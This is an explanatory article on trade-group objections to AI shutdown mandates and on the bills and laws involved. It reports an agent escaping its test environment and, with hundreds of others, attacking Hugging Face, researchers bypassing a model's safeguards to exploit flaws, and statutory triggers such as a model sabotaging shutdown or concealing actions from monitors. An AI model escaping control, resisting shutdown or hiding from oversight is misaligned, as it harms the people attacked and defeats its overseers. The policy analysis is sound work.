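# Industry objections to mandatory AI shutdown capabilities

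## What is a shutdown mandate, and who objects to one?

A shutdown mandate is a legal rule that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be stoppable or lets a public authority order a company to stop it. The popular name for the mechanism is "kill switch". Lawmakers in the United States have proposed such rules mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Trade groups, which companies fund to represent their shared interests to lawmakers, have opposed these proposals since at least March 2024, and some investors and think tanks have joined them.

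In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), argued that no rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene when a system begins to behave dangerously. Trade groups argue that such a rule would itself do harm. In March 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote a letter on behalf of itself and seven other associations opposing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It predicted that the bill would end up "not only chilling AI innovation, but also preventing AI's beneficial uses".

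These two claims address different questions. Lieu's office described what the law requires, which leaves open whether companies can already stop their systems without any law. CalChamber predicted the effects of a whole bill, which also contained safety certifications, incident reports, liability for misuse by others and customer checks by cloud companies. Two sentences of its letter cover the shutdown requirement, so the letter is weak evidence that this requirement alone would chill innovation.

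### How a hosted model runs, and what it means to stop one

Most people who use a frontier model use one that a company hosts. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. The company loads copies of the file onto servers in its own data centres or a cloud provider's. A user's request travels over the internet to one of these servers, which uses the weights to compute a reply (a step called inference) and sends it back. Because the user never holds the weights, whoever runs the servers can stop the model, and can do so at several points.

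The earliest point at which a developer can shut a model down is during training, by halting the run before the model is finished. SB 1047 defined "full shutdown" as ceasing to train a covered model as well as ceasing to operate it. (A covered model is one that meets a law's threshold, usually a figure for computing power, training cost or revenue.) After training, the developer can end inference, which means the model stops running and nobody inside or outside the company gets a reply. A milder step is to cut access, where the model keeps running but the company refuses requests from one account, one group of users or every customer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mentions still gentler steps, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A set of steps like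 these, short of full shutdown, is called a graduated response.

The difference between ending inference and cutting access matters in practice. In July 2026, shortly before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, an autonomous agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT and a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and OpenAI was evaluating it internally at the time. Because no customer was using the agent, closing accounts would have achieved nothing, and OpenAI would have had to stop the running process.

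Shutdown is further complicated by agents, which are models that take actions through other software. To do that, an agent needs credentials such as passwords, access keys and perhaps authority to make payments. Revoking them cuts off the agent's access to a mailbox or a database even if the model keeps running, but the person best placed to revoke them is often the owner of the mailbox, who may have no dealings with the developer. Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful* that when he tried out an agent, he opened a new email account for it and kept it out of his own because he could not predict what it would do with what it found there. Ending inference prevents an agent from making new decisions but does not reverse old ones. If the agent has already deleted a database or started a program on somebody else's machine, switching off the model will not restore the database or stop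 the program.

Finally, an authority can have a product withdrawn from the market. Lieu compares his proposal to the powers American regulators already have over contaminated food, hazardous toys and cars with safety defects. The comparison works well for a hosted service, where withdrawal has much the same effect as cutting off everyone's access, but less well for software installed on customers' own machines, because a ban on new sales doesn't remove existing copies.

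### Being able to stop, and being told to stop

The term "shutdown mandate" can refer to two legal instruments, and a law may contain either or both. A capability duty requires a company to build and maintain the technical means to stop a system. A shutdown order requires a company to slow, suspend or stop a particular system when a public authority tells it to. The AI Kill Switch Act has a subsection for each and sets a heavier penalty for defying an order than for lacking the means to stop a system.

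In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, Roll Call reported, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and access resumed.

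In effect, this was a shutdown order without a capability duty. Lieu takes it as proof that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide outage. That reading is fair, but the episode also supports the other side a little. Anthropic took two hosted models offline although no shutdown statute had required it to keep the means of doing so, which suggests that the crudest form of the capability already exists for hosted models. The company lacked the finer control needed to comply without cutting off its American customers. A capability duty might have supplied that control if it had required a graduated response, but not if it had required only an off switch.

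Many of the objections apply to only one of the two instruments. Complaints about engineering cost, technical feasibility and the publication of weights concern the capability duty, and would stand even if no official ever issued an order. Other critics are worried about the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, regard it as dangerously unclear who would pull the trigger, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Their concern has much less force against a law that requires a company to keep an off switch but lets the company decide when to use it. An order achieves nothing if the company has no means of obeying it, whereas a capability is useful even without an order.

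### Developers, deployers and the meaning of "risk-based"

The developer trains a model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. A bank that builds a customer assistant on a hosted OpenAI model is a deployer. It can turn off its assistant but not the underlying model, and if OpenAI turns off the model, the assistant stops working even if the bank objects. One company can be both developer and deployer. In April 2024, BSA, the Business Software Alliance, asked California's legislators to rewrite SB 1047 to distinguish between developers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Cloud companies are also part of that chain. CalChamber attacked the bill's customer checks and kill switch requirements together in *FLOOR ALERT* (2024), a flyer urging State Assembly members to vote no, and warned that customers would leave US-based cloud providers.

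An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it on machines the developer does not control. Trade groups usually call such models "open source". The developer can shut down any copy it hosts, but not the copies other people run. CalChamber therefore complained in its letter that a duty to build in full shutdown, combined with liability for what others do with a model, would impede open release. Some people outside industry shared the worry. CalChamber publicised an argument by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, that programmers will hesitate to build on software if they fear somebody may delete it.

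Risk-based regulation imposes duties that grow with the likelihood and severity of harm. Hardly anyone in this debate opposes it, but the two sides disagree over what to measure. The trade groups look at how a system is used. BSA considers a use high-risk if it determines a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit or education, among other things. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) says a law should "avoid regulating the technology itself". On that view, a duty that applies to a model because it was expensive to train is not risk-based. Supporters of shutdown mandates look at what the most capable systems could do if their operators lost control of them, whatever product they were running in. A chatbot that helps with recipes is low-risk by the trade groups' measure, but by the supporters' measure its risk depends on the model behind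 it.

### Who objects

Two of the objectors represent business in general. CalChamber, which led the coalition against SB 1047, describes itself as the largest broad-based business advocate to government in California. The US Chamber of Commerce does similar work nationally. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so nearly all the members of both chambers are users of AI, and the chambers' arguments reflect this. The US Chamber's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, focused on small businesses and startups that rely on open-source models to compete with larger firms.

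The other six represent technology companies:

- The Computer and Communications Industry Association, or CCIA, is an international association of communications and technology firms, whose members by its own count employ more than 1.6 million people.
- TechNet calls itself a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives.
- The Software and Information Industry Association, or SIIA, joined CCIA and TechNet in signing CalChamber's March 2024 letter.
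- BSA (2024) presents itself as the leading advocate for the global software industry.
- NetChoice (2026) represents what it calls leading internet companies committed to free expression and commerce.
- Chamber of Progress is a self-described centre-left industry coalition. In Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) it adds that its corporate partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them.

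In August 2025, BSA listed OpenAI and Microsoft among its members, alongside Salesforce, Workday, Zoom and many other sellers of business software. A shutdown mandate would affect these companies quite differently. OpenAI would have to maintain the switch, while a firm whose product runs on another company's model would mostly have to deal with the consequences if someone used the switch.

These eight organisations should not be counted as eight independent assessments, because they sign one another's letters. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA and CCIA all signed a May 2025 letter against a New York bill on frontier models, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). In the letter, they objected to placing duties on developers before a model is in use.

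Several prominent opponents are not trade groups. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with a financial stake in AI companies, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 with a mixture of companies and research institutions, promotes open AI development. It argued that burdens on open-source work would leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. Think tanks don't represent member companies, though companies may donate to them. The R Street Institute signed the New York letter and an August 2024 request for a veto of SB 1047. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* includes that request, which NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also signed. The International Center for Law & Economics joined a separate letter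 from policy organisations, Chilson, Stout and colleagues' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which asked for the bill to be substantially changed or withdrawn.

Few of these organisations have said much about shutdown in particular. CalChamber has been the most explicit, and in January 2025 it still listed full shutdowns among SB 1047's "unworkable requirements". The trade groups' more recent statements concern other things. In April 2026 NetChoice opposed a Tennessee bill over its safety plans, audits and risk disclosures. In October, Tomkowitz (2026) set out the US Chamber's case against a package of New York City bills and asked the council to concentrate on clearly defined high-risk uses (*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). CCIA is mainly campaigning for a single national standard in place of state laws, according to Broadband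 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

None of the eight appears to have taken a public position on the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The documented industry objections to shutdown mandates are therefore largely objections to SB 1047, and not all of them apply to the federal bill. For example, the federal bill as introduced would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the system in question, so an argument about the burden on startups has to be about indirect effects.

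The objections, in the order in which the following sections examine them, are these:

1. A shutdown mandate regulates a technology instead of its dangerous uses, and so abandons risk-based regulation.
2. It imposes one rule on systems that differ widely in the harm they could do, and on companies that differ in how much control they have.
3. Nobody can recall published weights, so a duty to be able to stop every copy would put an end to open-weight releases.
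4. Developers cannot build a shutdown that works reliably, or can do so only at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.
5. The power to shut a system down could do more harm than it prevents, or even, as the headline of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) has it, bring on the catastrophe.
6. The duty, and the legal uncertainty around it, would slow innovation and drive investment elsewhere.

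## What do the laws and bills require?

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found that Congress has enacted no federal regime for halting AI systems, and that US state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system. The American debate is therefore about three bills, which differ in whom they cover, what must be stoppable, who may order a stop, what triggers it and what penalty applies. The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have enacted their own rules, which resemble the American bills less than their shared terms suggest.

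### SB 1047

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to developers, meaning those who performed the initial training of a covered model. A model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million, as the developer reasonably assessed it from average cloud prices when training began. Anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model also counted as a developer if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation, so regulators could not have extended coverage to a model trained for less, however capable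 it was.

A "full shutdown" had to cover the model and all the "derivatives" the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. A company could not have complied by switching off its chatbot while the same weights kept running in another of its products. The requirement did not cover copies that other people ran on their own machines, because the developer did not control them.

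The bill required a developer to have this capability before training began. When using it, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. The bill set no notice period and required no backup, and a developer that had considered the risk could still have gone ahead with the shutdown.

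The bill let the developer set the conditions for a shutdown, but required it to describe them in detail in a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. Vague or lax conditions would have carried some legal risk, because the quality of the protocol counted in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Ignoring strict conditions would also have carried some risk, because the developer had to implement the protocol as written, and an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

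SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown, so objections that assume such a power do not apply to it. The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, so a court might have ordered a shutdown.

A developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. Those fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that had no off switch but had harmed nobody could have faced an injunction, but not a fine unless the attorney general could show that the missing switch was itself an imminent risk.

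The bill placed a second shutdown duty on companies that rent out computing clusters. It defined a cluster as machines linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, usable for training AI and with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models".

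That wording went further than the developer's duty. It extended to all the customer's models, covered or not, and the critical infrastructure clause did not apply because it bound only developers. A cloud company would have had no duty under the bill to ask whether a power grid depended on a customer's servers before cutting them off. The fines were small by comparison: $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and at most $10 million for a related series. CalChamber's complaint about cloud providers was aimed at this duty, the more loosely drafted of the two.

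An intermediate draft of the California bill required the shutdown capability only until a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". To claim the exemption, a developer had to provide reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. An earlier draft set a stricter test, under which the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility". A committee of the California State Assembly then proposed removing the exemption, and the final text has none. This made the bill less sensitive to risk, because by August 2024 it required a shutdown capability for every covered model, including any that its developer could show to be harmless.

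### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Like SB 1047, it starts from $100 million of computing power, but it has no operation count, and the Secretary of Homeland Security determines the cost instead of the developer. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system above that threshold, or a system that incorporates one.
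- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The first condition could cover a very large deployer. A software company that earned $500 million from a hosted product built on OpenAI's model would seem to meet all three conditions, although it could cut off only its own customers and could not stop inference at OpenAI. The third condition is based on the previous year, so a company in its first year of selling a powerful model would not be covered until the following January. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

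These thresholds could change, because the Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions of covered company and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would consider factors including the burden on small businesses, the potential to advance AI capabilities in national security and the way a company makes its weights available. The bill sets no minimum for the new thresholds, so the updated definitions could cover smaller firms, as opponents say, though the bill as introduced does not. Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which security incidents the bill covers, but the rulemaking clause covers only companies and technology.

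CISA would also have 90 days to issue a rule on the capability duty. The rule would have to require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the bill would require developers of AI systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". However, the text lists throttling only among the graduated responses that the Secretary must consider requiring, and CISA could leave those out of the rule. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

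Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention halting a training run, and it never defines "shut down". CISA would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days of enactment, a deadline three months after the one for the binding rule. Companies could therefore have to comply with the rule before CISA had published any guidance on how to do so.

#### When Homeland Security could order a stop

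The bill's second instrument is a shutdown order. The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could issue one on determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
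- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Lieu's office described this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower than that in one respect, because an incident must already have happened and a credible warning would not be enough. It is also much broader, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth kind would include an agent that pursued some trivial goal of its own. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

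A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users as far as practicable. It would also have to confirm compliance, which the department would verify. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

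H.R. 9917 would require far more procedure than Anthropic got in June 2026. According to Perez, the Commerce Department did not publish its directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic contested the directive. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and H.R. 9917 would meet at least some of those conditions.

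However, the bill probably would not have applied to that episode. The government acted because researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had reported that the model resisted shutdown, hid anything or caused damage, so an order would have required treating a model that obeys a malicious user as one pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Even then, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from all four kinds of incident, and the researchers' work may have been such testing.

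The same exclusion makes it unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack. Later investigations, which Perez cites, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved and 700 of them joined the attack, rather than the single agent first reported. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could answer that its internal evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The two sides would also dispute whether the bill covers the unreleased model, because it applies to technology that a company makes available to others. CISA could change that requirement by rule, but Congress would have to fix the definition of an incident.

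#### Fines and the 30-day cure

Roll Call's figures for the fines match the bill's text. The maximum daily fine is $2 million for any violation, including a late incident report (companies have 15 days), and $20 million for violating the section on orders. Both fines require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If fined the maximum, a company at the bill's revenue minimum would lose a year's revenue from its system after defying an order for 25 days.

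A separate clause softens this considerably, because a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. As the bill is worded, if the government ordered a shutdown and the switch failed because of a software fault, a company that repaired the fault within 30 days of finding it would owe nothing. This protects companies worried about fines for an honest engineering failure, but it also weakens the incentive to test the switch in advance.

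### Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought a simpler proposal to the Senate in September 2026. Before its introduction, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that it would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Kennedy said on the Senate floor that anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States must give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On that description, the bill requires a shutdown capability but does not provide for shutdown orders, so it is closer to SB 1047 than to H.R. 9917.

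Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill. Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". That depends on what counts as an advanced model, and Kennedy did not define the term in the remarks that The Express Tribune reported. A threshold like those in the other two bills would exempt most of Paul's examples, although a prescription tool that ran on a covered model would still stop working if that model were shut down.

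### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its shutdown requirement to high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The company that puts the system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must build this in and explain the oversight measures in the instructions for use.

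The overseers work for the deployer. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must suspend its use of the system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank scored loan applicants with a tool built on a frontier model, it would suspend the tool, and the model would remain available to everyone else. Under SB 1047, the developer would have shut down the model itself, which would also have disabled the bank's tool.

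Perez points out that no public authority can press the Article 14 stop button. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the national authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days, and must restrict or ban it if the company does not comply. An authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous. Perez treats these as powers over market access, but notes in a footnote that the Act's definition of recall includes "disabling the use" of a system already with deployers. This makes a European recall more like an American shutdown order than it first appears, though much slower.

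Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind on which companies build many different products. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to withholding or withdrawing a model when they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. Under the code, those risks include people losing the ability to shut a model down.

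| | Who is covered | What must be stoppable | Who can require a stop | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, developers | Those who train a model with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Training, and every copy the developer controls | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sues | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if there is harm or imminent risk |
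| SB 1047, cluster operators | Operators whose customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model | Resources the customer uses to train or run models | The operator, or a court if the attorney general sues | None specified | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with $500 million in revenue from a system that used over $100 million of computing | Inference, user access and the whole system | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | For an order, a covered incident that has occurred | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |
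| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | The individual system, halting in a safe state | The deployer's overseers; authorities can order withdrawal or recall | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | The model's availability on the market | The European Commission | A Commission request under Article 93 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

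### How rare binding stop rules are

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also surveyed forty instruments to see how often AI rules address stopping AI systems. The sample consists of national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, plus the technical standards and company policies used alongside them. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit an output, such as bans on deepfakes. The survey covers only enacted measures, so it excludes the three American bills.

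To count as a binding stop requirement, a provision had to give someone the power to order an interruption of a system or service, or oblige someone to carry one out or make it possible. Suspending a single abusive user did not count. Seven instruments passed:

- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's 2023 rules on generative AI
- China's 2026 rules on human-like AI
- South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization
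- South Korea's Framework Act on AI
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two states' 2025 laws on frontier models, did not.

The other thirty-three either do not address halting or address it without legal force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, for instance, covers the capacity to halt but is voluntary. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in their own safety frameworks to delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but no law enforces these commitments.

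Perez's survey suggests that governments that have legislated on AI have seldom required anyone to be able to stop it. The figure of seven out of forty does not show how often legislatures have rejected stop rules, because nine of the forty are technical standards or corporate frameworks, most of which could not bind anyone. Another thirteen are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts individually. Perez also concedes that the list is probably not exhaustive.

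Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, the Korean informatization act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others apply to a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, can require a company to revoke a customer's licence, and Korea's AI act can lead to an order to stop providing a system. For a chatbot on a company's own servers the difference is small, since ending the service ends most of what the model does. The difference matters more for a system like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which had no customers and no service to suspend.

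Korea's "emergency shutdown" provision, Article 60 of the informatization act, is weaker than its title implies. A minister may recommend that providers of intelligent information services adopt an emergency shutdown, but cannot require them to build one. Anyone who receives a request to activate it must comply unless there is good cause to refuse. This is close to a shutdown order, but a company that ignored the recommendation might have nothing to activate. Vietnam's 2025 law goes further. Under Perez's classification, it gives public authorities the power to order a halt to both the operation of systems and their presence on the market.

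Perez's main criticism is that none of the seven fully explains how to coordinate an interruption across the companies involved, what evidence to preserve or when a system may start again. H.R. 9917 would fill part of that gap by requiring companies to preserve weights and records, but it sets no condition or deadline for lifting an order. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic had to work this out as they went. Access to the two models returned in stages and was complete on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass that had prompted the directive.

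## Do shutdown mandates undercut risk-based regulation?

The broadest objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated a technology when it should have regulated the dangerous things people do with it. Laid out as an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm a model does depends on how people use it.
2. A duty that applies to a model because of its size or cost takes no account of how people use it.
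3. The duty therefore burdens large models that do harmless work and misses small models that do dangerous work.

BSA (2024) argued for the first premise in an April letter to a California Senate committee. It wrote that a covered model might one day support critical infrastructure or health care, or help someone invent a recipe or draft an email, and that each use carries its own risks. In June, BSA (2024) repeated the point to the State Assembly and added that different uses may call for different safeguards.

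In the March 2024 letter, which CCIA (2024) co-signed, CalChamber's coalition wrote that equating size with risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because smaller models can be much riskier than large ones. SIIA (2024) and nine other associations sent the same passage to another committee in May, and CalChamber used a shorter version in its August flyer. None of these documents includes an example of a small model that is more dangerous than a large one. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing the bill.

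CalChamber also complained in the flyer that the bill judged models by "computing power and cost rather than capability". This is hard to reconcile with the flyer's objection to regulating "the technology itself", because capability is a property of the model, whatever product the model runs in. A law that measured whether a model could help design a pathogen would still regulate the technology. The complaint about computing power and cost implies that legislators should measure capability directly, while the objection to regulating technology implies that they should leave models alone and regulate products.

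The flyer compared SB 1047 to a law that makes designers of engines above a certain horsepower guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around one. The comparison is mainly about liability, and it is fair for a model whose weights other people have downloaded. It works less well for a requirement that developers be able to shut down a hosted model, because an engine maker gives up control of an engine when it sells it, while a hosted model keeps running on servers the developer owns or rents.

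### Which uses count as high-risk

BSA wanted the law to address high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about housing, jobs and credit. These decisions matter a great deal to the people they affect, but shutdown bills are meant for other problems. A bank can correct a biased loan decision by turning off its scoring tool, without anyone having to halt a frontier model.

In its April letter, BSA listed detecting, preventing and responding to cybersecurity threats among the everyday uses that present few risks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after researchers got it to find and exploit security flaws. Defenders and attackers can use the same model to find the same flaws, so a regulator can learn little about the danger from a label such as "cybersecurity".

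The Hugging Face attack is even harder to classify by use. The agents came from an internal test of cyber capabilities, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, as Perez notes. A rule that applied only to products in high-risk settings would not have covered them.

These episodes support the main reply to the objection, which is that a general-purpose model has no single use by which to rate its risk. Every frontier model is high-risk if judged by the worst thing a person might do with it, but none is if judged by a typical conversation. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability before training began, when a model has no uses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill as resting instead on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". The difficulty of rating a model by its uses doesn't make that assumption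 true, but it does mean that a list of high-risk uses is not enough to regulate general-purpose models by risk.

BSA now seems to accept this. In June 2026, BSA (2026) called a draft federal bill on frontier models "credible and substantive" and asked to comment on its model definitions and thresholds. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA still argued that legislation should follow the risk a use creates, but added that special rules may be appropriate for frontier models that pose "material national security risks", such as expert-level help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. It proposed identifying those models by a high compute threshold combined with an evaluation of their capabilities.

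This is very different from BSA's position in 2024, but it does not amount to accepting a shutdown duty. BSA wrote the letter thirteen days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill and did not discuss shutdown in it. BSA also does not speak for CalChamber and the US Chamber, which have continued to ask for rules based on use.

### Risk-based rules that contain a stop

The European Union is the simplest example of a stop requirement within risk-based regulation. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy in eight jurisdictions and describes the EU's as a legal model built around risk classification, in which a company's duties depend on the system and the company's role. Those duties include a stop button for high-risk systems.

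The example also helps the trade groups, because the EU requires a stop button roughly where BSA wanted one, on high-risk uses. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. As BSA listed them in June 2024, the resulting duties are to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, document serious incidents and protect against cyberattack, with no duty to build a shutdown capability. BSA was therefore right that SB 1047 went further than European law, at least on this point. But the Act, BSA's own example of a risk-based law, also uses computing power to decide which models deserve extra attention.

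Experience with the European stop button is still very limited. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a 2026 regulation changed the timetable for several of the high-risk duties.

American trade groups have praised a framework that includes deactivation. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, BSA, SIIA, TechNet and seven other associations described the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework as "robust, flexible, voluntary, and risk-based". According to Perez, the framework calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems. These groups would find it hard to argue that an off switch has no place in risk management. They disagree with legislators over whether the law should require one.

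Legislators can also write a stop duty based entirely on how an AI system is used, regardless of the model's size. California's PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill on companion chatbots, did not become law. It would have required the operator to stop a chatbot from replying if a user gave two credible signs of a personal crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

The office of Rep. Ted Lieu counters that the AI Kill Switch Act concentrates on the most powerful systems and on catastrophic harm. The thresholds are high, but the triggers for an order go well beyond catastrophes.

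The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, however, would require companies to be able to suspend a risky "use pattern". A developer could then block a dangerous kind of request while the model kept answering harmless ones, such as requests for recipes. This requirement is the closest that either SB 1047 or the federal bill comes to regulating use.

### Computing power and revenue as filters

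Legislators favour computing power as a threshold partly because a developer can estimate it before a model exists, whereas capabilities can be tested only afterwards. A high threshold also excludes nearly all developers. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 1047 in June 2024, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power that the bill required for coverage.

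CalChamber made this point when it called the limited duty exemption in an earlier draft a "catch-22", because a developer would have to claim it before the training that would show whether it applied. The complaint was overstated, since according to the letter that SIIA signed in May, a developer that could not yet decide whether the exemption applied had to keep a shutdown capability until it could, which implies that training could go ahead in the meantime. The committee nevertheless quoted the complaint when it proposed abolishing the exemption, and added that exempting any model above the threshold made little sense. The associations' criticism thus helped to remove an exemption meant for safe models.

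The committee acknowledged that computing power can overstate or understate a model's danger. It thought that models above 10²⁶ operations might prove "completely harmless" and that a 10²⁵ model might one day cause a critical harm. It did not claim to know where the dangerous level lies and expected evidence to emerge later.

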